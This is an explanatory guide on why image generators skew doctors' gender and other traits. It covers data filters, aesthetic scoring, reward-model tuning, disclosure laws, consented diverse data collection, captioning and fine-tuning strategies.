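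weight = P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, that image gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. Images that resemble the removed ones therefore count more. With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original levels, and the model's output came closer to that of the model trained on unfiltered data.

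Reweighting restored only the mix that existed before filtering, including any skew it already had. The filter's effect on doctors may also have been small. If women were 25% of the doctors and the filter removed 14% of the women and 6% of the men, women would still be about 23% of the doctors left. The effect could be much larger for jobs where many pictures of women are sexualised, as Kay and colleagues found for construction workers in image search.

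A developer can test a filter by counting the people in each occupation before and after it runs. If T is the original share of women, and the filter keeps a fraction k_w of the women and k_m of the men, the new share is:

T × k_w ÷ [T × k_w + (1 − T) × k_m]

For example, if 30% of the doctors are women, and the filter keeps 60% of the women and 80% of the men, about 24% of the remaining doctors will be women.

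### Filters for good-looking images

Many developers also remove images that look dull or badly made. One widely used tool, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, scores images from 1 to 10. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on images selected with it. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.2 billion images that the tool had scored 4.5 or higher. Only about 625,000 of them scored 6.5 or higher, a common threshold for high quality.

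The researchers checked whether certain words appeared in captions above the 6.5 threshold more or less often than chance would predict. Of the terms for identity groups, "woman" or "women" had the strongest positive association with passing the threshold. Captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely to pass. The top group had 15,706 captions that mentioned women, 102 with "gay", nine with "transgender" and none with "non-binary".

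These are counts of words, not people, so they may miss many images of men whose captions don't mention gender. The audit also doesn't cover the images that failed the first cut at 4.5, and it gives no results by occupation.

The tool reflects the taste of a fairly small group. About 60% of its training images came from an English-language photography contest site, and 34% were AI-generated images rated by 294 enthusiasts, mostly Western. Another 6% were images with logos, rated by 18 volunteers. Christoph Schuhmann, the German teacher who founded LAION, chose the model and the balance between these sources largely by his own judgement.

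A filter that favours women doesn't directly explain why a generator draws doctors as men. But it could let through more portraits of women without letting through more images of women doctors, which might help explain the skew towards women that Kim and colleagues found in unprompted images. Nobody has tested this explanation.

The same before-and-after count works for aesthetic filters. A developer can also compare the average scores for images of women and men doctors, and look at the images that scored just below the threshold. If the filter rejects ordinary hospital photographs of women but keeps glamorous portraits, the share of women could stay the same while their portrayal gets worse.

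### Tuning a model to please people

After the main training, many developers tune a generator towards images that people prefer. They collect people's choices between images and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a new image. They then adjust the generator so that its images score higher on the reward model.

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) found that this process rewards attractive faces. The researchers asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the images were AI-generated. Two faces in each set were actually real photographs, so the researchers could compare people's choices between equally real images.

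Participants tended to give a higher rank to the real face they found more attractive, even when asked to judge image quality (p = 0.0018). The effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. However, they rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so the rankings may have influenced the ratings.

The researchers edited 100 face photographs to see whether reward models had learned the same preference. They changed 40 attributes one at a time, including age, make-up and attractiveness, to make 16,000 images. The table shows how closely each model's score followed the strength of the "attractive" edit.

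| Reward model | Correlation with attractiveness |
|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 |
| PickScore | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 |
| MPS | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 |

Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with scores of all 40 attributes in every model except ImageReward, whose rating instructions put less weight on personal taste. Editing one attribute can accidentally change others, but HPSv3 also scored unedited photographs of attractive people higher, with a correlation of 0.35.

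The researchers then used reward models to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a generator that draws only faces. The faces became more attractive, younger and more often female. In the face-only generator, non-white faces often became white.

A separate experiment left the generator unchanged and searched for starting noise that would raise the reward. Of 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and three from female to male. Optimizing for the reward also overrode the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", raising the average attractiveness of faces from the generator PixArt-α from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

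Companies have a commercial reason to accept this shift, because public leaderboards rank generators by people's choices between pairs of images. In a simulated leaderboard, attractive AI faces scored about 124 points higher than less attractive real ones, equivalent to winning about two thirds of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller.

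None of these experiments tested doctors or other occupations. The tuning mostly moved faces towards women, so it is an unlikely cause of an all-male set of doctors. It is a more plausible cause when a generator draws many women doctors who are all young and glamorous. Their youth alone doesn't prove that tuning is the cause, because women also look younger than men across occupations in ordinary online images, according to a study of 1.4 million images described in Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online*.

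To test whether tuning caused the skew, a developer can run the model from before and after tuning with the same prompts, seeds and settings. If the skew appears only in the later version, new training photographs may not fix it, since further preference tuning could bring it back. Mannering and colleagues also made the reward models' scores depend less on attractiveness, by subtracting the part of each score that it explained. For HPSv3's scores of Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, this cut the correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09.

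Distillation, which trains a faster model to imitate a slower one, needs the same before-and-after test. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored Stable Diffusion XL and three distilled versions by how closely their output matched population or workforce statistics. The original scored 89.3 out of 100, and the distilled versions scored 85.8 to 87.8.

Those differences may be more serious than they look, because the scoring formula can give a high score to heavily skewed images. A generator that drew no women doctors would still score about 93 for gender when compared with a workforce that is 38% women.

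### Too few pictures, or the wrong associations?

Luo and colleagues argue that a shortage of training pictures of a group can't by itself explain why an image generator leaves that group out. If the problem were simply too few pictures of Black people, they reason, the model should produce too few images of them whatever the prompt.

They compared each model's output for favourable and unfavourable prompts, such as "rich" and "poor". Their measure runs from 0 to 1:

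- Near 0, the model over-represents the same group in both cases, which they call ignorance.
- Near 1, it over-represents a group in one case and under-represents it in the other, which they call discrimination.

All eight models scored between 0.63 and 0.66, so they leaned towards discrimination. The paper reports one combined figure per model, which doesn't show whether gender, race or age contributed most.

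Other research supports the claim that a group's overall numbers don't fully explain the skew. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) prompted Midjourney, DALL·E and Stable Diffusion for images of a person, a competent person and a warm person. Women appeared more often than men for "person" and "warm person" but less often for "competent person", a pattern that a general shortage of pictures of women couldn't produce. The results varied between the generators.

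A shortage of one group within a single role could make a model look discriminatory by Luo and colleagues' measure. Suppose women are half of all the people in a collection, but 20% of the doctors and 90% of the nurses. A model that copies these proportions will look discriminatory, and the collection has too few pictures of women doctors. The researchers treat scarcity as a reason for more diverse data, and learned associations as a reason for new algorithms. In this example, more pictures of women doctors would address both the scarcity and the association.

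One of their own results points to the same kind of shortage. A distilled model they tested showed women 51% of the time when asked for a "tennis player", but only 22% of the time when asked for a South Asian tennis player. They suggest that the training data had too few pictures of South Asian women as athletes, even if it had enough pictures of women, South Asian people and athletes separately.

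Luo and colleagues also note that PixArt-Σ, which was trained on far fewer images, had about the same discrimination score as the other models. This is weak evidence against scarcity as the cause, because PixArt-Σ also differs in its design and captions. It also shows only that the total number of images isn't decisive, since a small collection and a large one can have the same proportion of women among their doctors.

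A developer can get a first indication from three prompts: "a person", "a doctor" and "a female doctor".

- If women are rare for both "a person" and "a doctor", the data or the tuning may under-represent women in general.
- If women are common for "a person" but rare for "a doctor", the problem is specific to the role.
- If "a female doctor" produces convincing and varied women doctors, the model has learned how to draw them but doesn't do so by default. Captions or guidance are then the main suspects.
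- If the same prompt produces men, near-identical women or caricatures, the model probably needs more and better examples.

### When generated images become training data

Users publish generated images on websites and sell them through stock libraries, and developers then collect them to train the next model. Some developers also add generated images deliberately, as Adobe did for Firefly Image Model 5. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor was trained partly on generated images, so those images can influence which real photographs pass its filter.

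A simple model shows when this loop becomes serious. Let r be the share of women among doctors in real photographs, g the fraction of training images that are generated, and k the model's output share divided by its training share. If every generation of models follows the same pattern, the share of women in the training data settles at:

T = (1 − g) × r ÷ (1 − g × k)

The table uses r = 38% and k = 0.5, so each model draws women half as often as they appear in its training data.

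| Generated images in the training data | Women in the training data | Women in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38% | 19% |
| 5% | 37% | 19% |
| 13% | 35% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 90% | 7% | 3% |

When generated images make up 5% or 13% of the collection, the loop makes little difference, and most of the gap in the output comes from the model's own amplification. The loop becomes serious only when that share is large. If the model reproduces the mix in its data exactly (k = 1), generated images don't change the mix at all.

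Real collections are messier because people choose which generated images to publish. Someone selling to a hospital might make a balanced set of doctors, which would shift the mix the other way. In Freixa and colleagues' comparison, the AI platforms were closer to gender balance than the photo libraries but showed younger people, so a loop could reduce one skew while increasing another.

To test for the loop, a developer can count the doctors in the dataset before and after removing images labelled as AI-generated, then train a model on each version. AI-generated images without labels will remain in both versions and hide part of the effect.

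### What a buyer can find out

Two disclosure laws now give buyers some information about training data. In the European Union, providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content, under rules that have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission. Its *General FAQ* says the summary should make training data more transparent and help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights.

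Adobe's summary, for example, gives little help to someone looking for the source of a skew. A buyer can learn from it that Adobe licensed images, used generated ones and took some from Flickr, but not which libraries supplied the licensed images or who appears in them. In July 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Adobe Firefly* (2026) gave the summary a C+ for transparency overall, but only about 17% for its section on private data sources.

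California's law, AB 2013, has required developers to post a summary on their own websites since 1 January 2026. It covers systems released since the start of 2022. As Popular AI (2026) explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, the summary has to address 12 topics, including:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the approximate number of data points and the kinds of data
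- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why
- when the developer collected the data
- whether it used synthetic data.

Information about data cleaning could help trace a skew, because it could reveal a filter. But the law requires only a high-level summary, so a developer could mention filtering without saying how many women it removed. Neither law requires a count of people by gender, skin tone or occupation.

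AB 2013 also faces a legal challenge from the AI company xAI, which argues that the law violates its right to free speech and could expose trade secrets. California replies that the summaries help people compare systems and see where biases might come from. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law (PPC Land, 2026). The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November but had published no decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

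Both laws apply to companies that offer AI systems or models, so a library that only licenses photographs doesn't have to publish these summaries. A developer buying from one has to use the contract to ask for the figures: how many doctors the collection shows, how many of them appear to be women, how often the captions state gender for women and for men, and how many of the images are AI-generated. If the vendor hasn't counted, the developer can ask for a random sample and do the count before paying for the rest.

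## Planning and running a diverse image collection

If women are scarce among the doctors in a training set, the developer can collect more pictures of them. A careless collection can introduce new stereotypes, or include people who never agreed to take part. The work usually goes in this order:

1. Count who is missing for each occupation.
2. Calculate how many new images to collect, and set quotas.
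3. Choose the sources and check their licences.
4. Get consent, pay people and ask them to describe themselves.
5. Write the captions.
6. Check for duplicates, fraud and new stereotypes.

### The gap table

A gap table compares the existing training images with the target mix. In this hypothetical example, each cell gives the current share, then the target share.

| Occupation | Women | Dark skin | Over 50 | Outside Europe and North America | Setting: with a patient |
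|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 20% → 38% | 6% → 20% | 12% → 30% | 9% → 25% | 35% → 50% |
| Surgeon | 8% → 22% | 5% → 20% | 15% → 40% | 8% → 25% | 60% → 60% |
| Nurse | 93% → 87% | 10% → 20% | 8% → 30% | 11% → 25% | 55% → 60% |

A collection can meet its target for each trait and still lack some combinations of traits. A set of 1,000 doctors with 380 women and 200 dark-skinned people would meet two of the targets for doctors, but all 200 dark-skinned doctors could be men. If gender and skin tone were unrelated, about 76 of them would be women. The developer therefore needs quotas for some combinations as well as for single traits.

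Setting a quota for every combination of attributes is impractical. Two genders, three skin tones, three age bands, six regions and four settings make 432 combinations, so 2,900 new images would average fewer than seven per combination.

Sony AI had this difficulty with FHIBE, a collection of photographs for testing whether vision software works equally well for different people. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) reports that the collection's 10,318 images fall into 1,234 groups by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. The largest group has 1,129 images, but the median group has nine.

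Sony asked for a roughly even spread over only 50 broader groups and still didn't get it. Hutiri and Hoag's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* reports that the collection has too many young people and too few older ones. A more realistic plan is to set firm quotas for a few important combinations, such as dark-skinned women and women operating on a patient, and to track the rest.

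### How many images to collect

If N is the number of existing images, p the present share of women, q the target share and b the share of women among the new images, the number to add is:

x = N × (q − p) ÷ (b − q)

For 10,000 doctor images with 20% women, the formula gives:

| Target | New images, if all show women | New images, if 80% show women |
|---|---|---|
| 38% women | 2,903 | 4,286 |
| 50% women | 6,000 | 10,000 |

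Including men makes the collection larger, but it avoids a problem that arises when photographs come from different sources. Those photographs look different, and a model can learn the difference. For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) collected photographs of everyday objects from around the world, then trained a simple classifier to distinguish them from photographs in two earlier collections. The classifier was right about 96% of the time, perhaps partly because the collections covered different regions and objects.

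If all the new pictures of women doctors are phone snapshots while those of men are still polished stock photographs, the generator could also learn to link gender with photo style. Including some pictures of men from the new source weakens that link.

The developer also has to order more images than the formula gives. Sony received 28,703 images and kept 36%. It rejected 6,868 for poor quality or because they didn't follow the instructions, and 5,855 because of problems with consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848 because the person submitting them might not have been the person shown, and it randomly removed images from groups that had more than it needed.

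At that rate, 2,903 usable images would take about 8,100 submissions, which would cost about $87,000 at Sony's average of $10.75 each. Getting 6,000 usable images would cost about $179,000. Sony also spent about $450,000 on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. None of these figures includes the time of its 25 staff. A project with simpler requirements might keep more images and spend less.

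### What reweighting can't add

The developer could balance the same set without collecting more images. Counting each of the 2,000 images of women four times gives them the same total weight as the 8,000 images of men. For a target of 38% women, a weight of about 2.5 is enough.

Reweighting repeats whatever is already in those 2,000 images. If they show only 150 different women, the model still learns from 150 women. If half of them show a woman with a child, half of the extra weight goes to such images. If none of them shows a woman surgeon over 60, reweighting cannot add one. New images can add people, settings and combinations that were missing.

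Ramaswamy and colleagues found some evidence that more of the existing kinds of images can't replace new ones. An object-recognition model trained on 250 images from their own collection recognised objects in the rest of that collection better than one trained on all 4,788 images of the same kinds of object in Dollar Street, a set of household photographs.

But training on a collection worked best when the test images came from that same collection. It took 3,000 of the new images to match 250 from Dollar Street in the test on Dollar Street. The experiment also tested recognition, so its results may not apply to image generation.

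It makes sense to reweight first if the existing images of women are varied, and to spend the collection budget on combinations that are missing or nearly missing.

The number of people matters as well as the number of images. At its launch in 2019, Getty Images' Project #ShowUs had 5,000 images of 179 women, or about 28 each, according to The Drum's *Dove and Getty Images launch photo project to transform public perception* (2019). At that rate, 2,900 new images would show about 104 women. Sony accepted at most ten images of each person, so 2,900 images would require at least 290 people. If someone took their pictures less than a week apart, Sony also asked for different clothes, places and times of day.

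### Choosing the sources

Buying from more vendors is usually the quickest option, but an ordinary stock licence may not allow training. Getty Images' *Content License Agreement*, updated in April 2026, forbids using its pictures or captions to train, fine-tune or evaluate an AI model without explicit authorisation. Getty also doesn't promise that the people shown agreed to such use. The developer would have to negotiate a separate licence and ask whether those people consented.

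Commissioned photographs give more control. Adobe runs "missions", which it describes as targeted sourcing of content its stock library lacks. Only selected contributors can take part, and Adobe advises them to cast people who authentically reflect diverse identities. It also tells contributors that their submissions feed both the stock library and its image generator, Firefly. It is unclear how many images the missions have produced or whether they have changed the images Firefly generates.

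Getty ran Project #ShowUs, a photography commission for advertising, with the soap brand Dove and the photography network Girlgaze. Women and non-binary photographers took all the pictures, and their subjects wrote their own search tags. By March 2021, the collection had over 14,000 images from more than 200 photographers in 41 countries, and companies had downloaded its images over 42,000 times, according to Getty Images' *Project #ShowUs Year Two Marks Impact on Brand Communications* (2021). So there was demand for such pictures, though only 18% of women in a survey for Getty said advertising represented them well.

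A developer can also pay members of the public to send in photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this through the data company Appen, which recruited more than 4,500 workers in six world regions. They received too few pictures of stoves until they explained that "stove" meant any electric, gas or induction cooking surface. A request for doctors could cause the same problem, since some contributors might send only pictures of people in white coats. A developer can catch such problems by testing the instructions in a pilot of a few hundred images before paying for thousands.

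Volunteers cost less, but the developer has less control over who takes part. Volunteer and professional photographers supplied Dollar Street's 38,479 images from 63 countries. Xiang and colleagues point out that Dollar Street's consent process didn't list AI development as a purpose, so later users can't assume that the people shown agreed to that use.

Hospital and newspaper archives may hold many pictures of real doctors at work. They also include pictures of patients and staff who never signed a release, and older archives reflect the workforce of their time.

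| Collection | Contents | Method | Cost | May a developer train a generator on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHIBE | 10,318 images of 1,981 people | Paid contributors, through data vendors | About $308,500, plus $450,000 in fixed costs | No, apart from a narrow exception |
| GeoDE | 61,940 images of objects | Paid contributors, through Appen | $1.08 per image | Contributors agreed to machine learning |
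| Adobe missions | Images missing from Adobe Stock | Selected stock contributors | Unknown | Adobe uses contributors' submissions for Firefly |
| Project #ShowUs | Over 14,000 images of women and non-binary people by 2021 | Commissioned photographers | Unknown | Not under Getty's standard licence |

Of these four, only FHIBE is limited to evaluation, though its terms also allow people to use it to train methods for detecting or reducing bias. Relying on that exception to fine-tune a generator to draw more varied doctors would be risky without Sony's written agreement, because the terms generally ban training. FHIBE would be a poor source of doctor images anyway, because its labels don't include occupations.

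GeoDE is for training as well as evaluation, and adding it to a standard training set improved object recognition. But it has no identifiable people, so it can't help correct stereotyped images of doctors either.

Getty's own image generator was trained on 479 million licensed images. Getty Images' *Summary of Training Content*, updated in July 2026, says the sources ensure diverse representation across ethnicities, ages and genders. It gives no figures for any group and doesn't mention Project #ShowUs.

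Collecting images with consent can also make them less varied. Xiang and colleagues compared collections using the Vendi score, which is higher when the images differ more. FHIBE, which was collected with consent, scored 70, while three web-based collections scored between 86 and 151. People in FHIBE tend to stand near the camera and in the middle of the frame. Two other collections made with consent scored only 29 and 42, so better instructions can close part of the gap with web-based collections.

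### Permission from the people shown

A photographer can license a picture without asking the person in it. This became a problem for IBM in 2019 with Diversity in Faces, a set of one million annotated photographs of faces. According to *IBM Diversity in Faces*, IBM created the set because existing collections were overwhelmingly made up of light-skinned people and men.

The photographs came from Flickr, where users had shared them under Creative Commons licences. As Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) reported, many photographers had never imagined this use, and the people shown hadn't consented. Santa Clara University's *Diverse Faces, Diverse Lenses* quotes an NBC News report that getting a photograph removed was "almost impossible".

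IBM replied that the project was for research and would make facial recognition more accurate. The lawyer David Harlow (2019) also defended it in *IBM’s Facial Recognition Database*. NBC had reported in its headline that IBM "scraped" the pictures without consent, which Harlow called hyperbole because the photographs were licensed. He was right about the copyright, but a copyright licence doesn't show that the person in the picture consented.

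Under a state law that protects biometric data, Illinois residents sued IBM and several companies that had allegedly used the collection. The case against IBM ended by agreement, while Microsoft, Amazon and Google won before trial, according to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*. The plaintiffs then amended their claim against Google, which settled in October 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*. These companies faced years of litigation despite their good purpose.

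Asking people directly doesn't guarantee real consent. In October 2019, the New York Daily News reported that Google had sent contractors to several US cities to scan faces for its Pixel phones. Route Fifty's *How an Attempt at Correcting Bias in Tech Goes Wrong* (2019) summarises the allegations:

- The contractors offered $5 gift cards in exchange for a scan.
- Google gave them daily quotas and told them to give priority to people with dark skin.
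- It encouraged them to approach homeless people.

One former worker said that the contractors looked for homeless Black people in Atlanta because they were less likely to talk to the media, according to The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* (2019). Others told the Daily News that the staffing firm Randstad had instructed them to hide that they were recording faces, Android Authority reported.

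Google said it wanted its new face unlock feature to be secure for as wide a range of people as possible. It suspended the programme after Atlanta's city attorney demanded answers, according to The Next Web's *Google exploited homeless black people to develop the Pixel 4’s facial recognition* (2019).

Google's aim was reasonable, since face unlock that works badly on dark skin is a real fault. But a daily quota rewards a contractor for each scan, even if the person scanned didn't understand what they were agreeing to. *About Face*, a 2021 survey of face datasets, says more generally that the pursuit of diversity can itself lead to violations of privacy.

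Sony tried to avoid such pressure by banning bonuses for recruiting other people. It also told vendors to give participants only technical help with signing up, so that nobody would rush them through the consent form. Participants learned the pay range before they started. They also had to pass a short English test, because all the documents were in English. The test kept people from signing something they couldn't read, but it also excluded many of the people a global collection might want, so translated forms would be better.

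### What the consent form should cover

For an image generator, the consent form should say that a company will use the pictures to train a model that makes new images of people, possibly for sale. It should name the risks, including that an output may resemble the person shown. A general release for "any purpose" might hold up in court, but a participant could reasonably feel misled by it.

Getty Images separates permission to use someone's picture from permission to train AI on it. In 2022, it introduced a model release form that covers the use of biometric data in AI training. Under its privacy terms, Getty uses pictures from a photo shoot to train models if the person has signed a specific release for sensitive data. A developer could copy this arrangement, so that someone can agree to appear in a hospital's brochure without agreeing to let their picture train an image generator.

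Adobe relied on broader wording in its agreement with stock contributors, which let it use their work to develop "new features and services", and it trained Firefly on that basis, according to Creative Bloq. Some contributors said Adobe hadn't told them, and asked for a way to opt out. Adobe answered that it had heard their concerns but was also hearing excitement about the new tools.

Letting participants withdraw is harder when their photographs are used for training than when they are used for testing. Sony promises to handle deletion requests within 30 days and to tell everyone who downloaded FHIBE to delete the old version. It warns participants that deletion won't affect software that others have already built. A generator's developer can delete a photograph from the training set, but the trained model will still have learned from it. The consent form should state whether the developer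 will retrain the model, and when.

A company that doesn't get proper consent for the data it collects can lose the models it trains on that data. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (Whitney and Norman, 2024) describes settlements in which the US Federal Trade Commission required companies that had collected data deceptively to delete models trained on it.

### Pay

Sony required vendors to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time each task took. The median payment to the people photographed was 12 times that minimum, and they kept the money even if they later withdrew.

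Stock contributors have less certainty about what they will be paid. Adobe paid a bonus on 17 September 2026 to people whose work it had considered for training Firefly, but the amounts varied and were at Adobe's discretion. Some contributors have also lost income as customers choose AI-generated pictures over theirs, according to TechRadar's *Creators slam Adobe over Firefly AI training*. For commissioned images, a developer can avoid much of the dispute over pay by stating a fixed fee for training before the shoot. The photographer and the people in the picture should each receive a share.

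### Recording sensitive traits

To check the quotas, the developer needs to know who is in the new images. The people shown are the best source for their own age, gender and ancestry, because anyone else would be guessing. Sony asked people for their pronouns instead of their gender identity, which they may prefer to keep private, and let them decline to answer several questions. It published disability and pregnancy figures only as totals.

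The developer should also label perceived gender and perceived skin tone with the method used in the output audit. How people describe themselves may differ from what a viewer sees, and generated people can't describe themselves. Without matching labels, the before-and-after comparison would mix two kinds of measurement.

Privacy law limits these records. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to information about racial or ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, so a developer will usually need explicit consent to record it. Under the same law, a photograph of a face can become biometric data when software processes it to identify someone. Using face recognition to check whether two contributors are the same person could therefore create a new legal duty, so it is safer to use contributor numbers supplied by the vendor.

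In the United States, the rules vary by state. Illinois, for example, requires written consent before a company collects certain biometric data. Sony excluded residents of Illinois, Texas, Washington and California from FHIBE, along with people in mainland China and in countries under US sanctions. Such exclusions reduce legal risk but leave well over a billion people out of a collection meant to be diverse.

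A developer can lower the risk by recording only the traits that have a quota, using broad age bands, and storing the answers separately from names. Asking about disability makes sense if the developer plans to show more disabled doctors, but not if nobody will use the answer.

### Filling the gaps with synthetic faces

Synthetic images seem to avoid these problems because nobody has to pose, sign a form or reveal their ethnicity. But Whitney and Norman argue that these images can let a company appear to have fixed a lack of diversity when it hasn't, which they call diversity-washing.

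In one example, software that builds artificial faces produced equal numbers of women and men when asked for a random mix of races, but most of the faces were white. The software had no options for Asian people, Middle Eastern people or Black women.

Their other example is Microsoft's FaceSynthetics, which contains 100,000 artificial people built from scans of 511 real ones. Only 30 of the scans were of Black men, and fewer were of Black women. Changing the hair, clothes and expression can turn 30 faces into thousands, but it can't reproduce the variety of real faces. A collection could meet a quota for images and still lack that variety, which is another reason to count the people behind the images.

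Whitney and Norman also argue that synthetic data can let companies bypass consent. If a company trains a model on artificial faces derived from photographs of real people, those people may never find out. Regulators would struggle to trace which models to delete if the original photographs turned out to have been collected deceptively.

These are arguments against careless use of synthetic data. Whitney and Norman accept synthetic data made from real data that people agreed to share. Their cases also concern facial recognition, where small differences between real faces matter more than they do in an illustration of a doctor. A generator could supply useful training images of women doctors if the ones it draws are already convincing and varied, but not if it draws the same young woman each time.

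For either kind, the developer should label the synthetic images, report them separately from photographs of real people, and record the model and photographs they came from.

### Writing the captions

New pictures of women may not help if their captions always mention gender. A plain prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" resembles captions that don't mention gender, so women need to appear under those captions too.

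Suppose the captions in the original 10,000 images state gender for 60% of the women and 20% of the men. That leaves 800 women and 6,400 men described only as doctors. The table shows what happens when the developer adds 2,903 images of women.

| Captions | Women among images with plain captions |
|---|---|
| Before the collection | 11% |
| All the new captions say "female doctor" | 11% |
| 60% of the new captions say "female doctor" | 23% |
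| None of the new captions state gender | 37% |
| Old and new captions state gender equally often for women and men | 38% |

In the second row, the developer has met the target of 38% women overall but hasn't changed the share that matters most for a plain prompt. The generator might get better at drawing "a female doctor" but still draw men when the prompt is just "a doctor".

Each image can have two captions, one that states the person's gender and one that doesn't, with the first used equally often for people of every gender. This is better than removing gender from every caption, which would fix prompts that don't mention gender but make it harder for users to ask for a woman or a man. The same rule applies to race, age and disability. If a collection captions Black doctors as "a Black doctor" and other doctors as "a doctor", the model learns that "a doctor" means someone who isn't Black.

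Software that writes captions needs checking for gender bias. Xiang and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to assign a gender label to each person in FHIBE. It gave a gender-neutral label to 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she". BLIP-2, which can describe images, got pronouns wrong about five times as often for people who use "she" as for people who use "he". Basing the gendered words in captions on each person's own answers avoids such errors.

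The people shown can also help word their descriptions, as they did for Project #ShowUs. A surgeon might prefer "a surgeon checking a scan" to "a smiling woman in scrubs", and the first would also be a better caption for the model.

### Checking what came in

Software can find exact copies by comparing files, and near copies by comparing how the images look. The developer should check the new images against the old ones too, since a second vendor may sell the same photographs.

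Fraud is harder to detect. Sony's vendors offered more money for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, which also gave contributors an incentive to submit photographs of strangers. The images Sony removed as suspicious were more likely to show older people, people with lighter skin and people of European, American or Oceanian ancestry. Removing them therefore worsened the shortage of some groups that the extra pay was meant to attract.

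Automated searches for copies on the web gave false alarms in 62% of matches, so people had to review the results. After the main checks, Sony's team searched by hand for pictures of 400 of the remaining people and found 14 of them (3.5%) online. For a collection of doctors, the vendor could also ask for proof of employment, unless the developer has decided to use actors and recorded that decision.

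Pictures from hospitals also need to be checked for patients and private information. Sony used a version of Stable Diffusion to paint over bystanders, badges, prescriptions and medical records in about 10% of its images. That is reasonable for a test set, but a generator trained on those images would learn partly from another generator's output. Photographing actors as patients, in a room without real records, avoids the problem.

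Finally, the developer should compare how the new images show women and men. This hypothetical collection would meet its quota for women:

| Main activity | Women doctors | Men doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Treating an adult | 30% | 55% |
| Treating or holding a child | 40% | 10% |
| Leading a team | 5% | 15% |
| Posing for the camera | 25% | 20% |

A model trained on these images might draw more women, but mostly as paediatricians. Some difference is realistic, because women make up a larger share of doctors in paediatrics than in most specialties. But a fourfold difference suggests that photographers followed a stereotype, or that their instructions didn't require anything else.

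With 300 images of each gender, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than eight percentage points, although the margin is wider if the same people appear repeatedly. The developer should make this comparison after the first few hundred images, while it still has money to commission images of women performing surgery, leading ward rounds and treating adults.

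## Training on the new images and checking the result

How a developer trains a model on new photographs affects how much its output changes. Several experiments show that a different mix of training images changes who appears in the output, sometimes more than intended. Most of these experiments are small, though, and the one closest to the doctor problem used generated images instead of photographs.

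### From scratch, continued training or fine-tuning

The developer can train a new model from scratch on the old and new images together. Continuing to train the existing model on a corrected mix of the two takes less compute, and fine-tuning it on a much smaller set takes the least.

Training a generator from scratch takes much more computation than fine-tuning one. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small generator from scratch, processing 256 images at each of 100,000 steps, or 25.6 million images counting repeats. A fine-tuning run can finish after about 100,000 images.

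The best evidence on whether the cheap option is enough comes from Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*. They trained more than 150 versions of CLIP, which matches images with text but doesn't draw. Each version saw a billion image-text pairs, and many switched partway between the original data and a balanced version, from which the researchers had removed about 10% of the examples. Two kinds of bias behaved differently:

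- The model's overall lean towards "man" or "woman", when a picture gave no clue, depended heavily on the data it saw last, even if that was only the final 10% of training.
- The link between gender and particular occupations changed gradually with the time spent on balanced data, whether that time came early or late.

A generator that draws doctors as men has a faulty link between gender and occupation. If generators behave like CLIP, fine-tuning could quickly make one draw more women in general, but it could take longer to make it draw more women as doctors. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore recommend using balanced data from the start.

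Even that left much of the bias in place. In a newer model of the same type, trained on 10 billion examples, balancing cut the largest gender gap for any occupation from 38.8 to 29.9 points on one set of test photographs and from 28.4 to 20.5 on another. The model also became slightly more accurate at recognising and retrieving images.

Fine-tuning is still a sensible first step because it takes little compute and the developer can measure the result within days. The same images can then go into the main training set for the next model.

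### How much new data to mix in

A few thousand new images could have little effect among a billion old ones, so the developer has to decide how often to use them in training. Friedrich and colleagues tested whether the number of images or their proportion matters. They added the same 96,000 violent, sexual and other unsafe images to a collection of 7.9 million and to one of a million. The model trained on the larger collection produced unsafe pictures 20.6% of the time, and the model trained on the smaller one 26.2%. When they shrank the collection but kept the proportion of unsafe images at 1.2%, the rate hardly changed, going from 20.6% to 21.5%.

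So the proportion mattered much more than the number, at least above about a million images. Unsafe content is only an analogy for gender or skin tone. The effect appeared almost entirely with prompts that tried to elicit unsafe pictures, whereas generators depict doctors as men even when the prompt doesn't mention gender. Still, controlled experiments on generators' training data remain rare, as Friedrich and colleagues point out.

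In the collection plan, adding 2,903 images of women to 10,000 existing images of doctors raised the share of women from 20% to 38%, and the new images made up 22.5% of the total. With a million existing images, training would have to use each new image about 100 times as often as each existing one for the new images to make up the same 22.5%.

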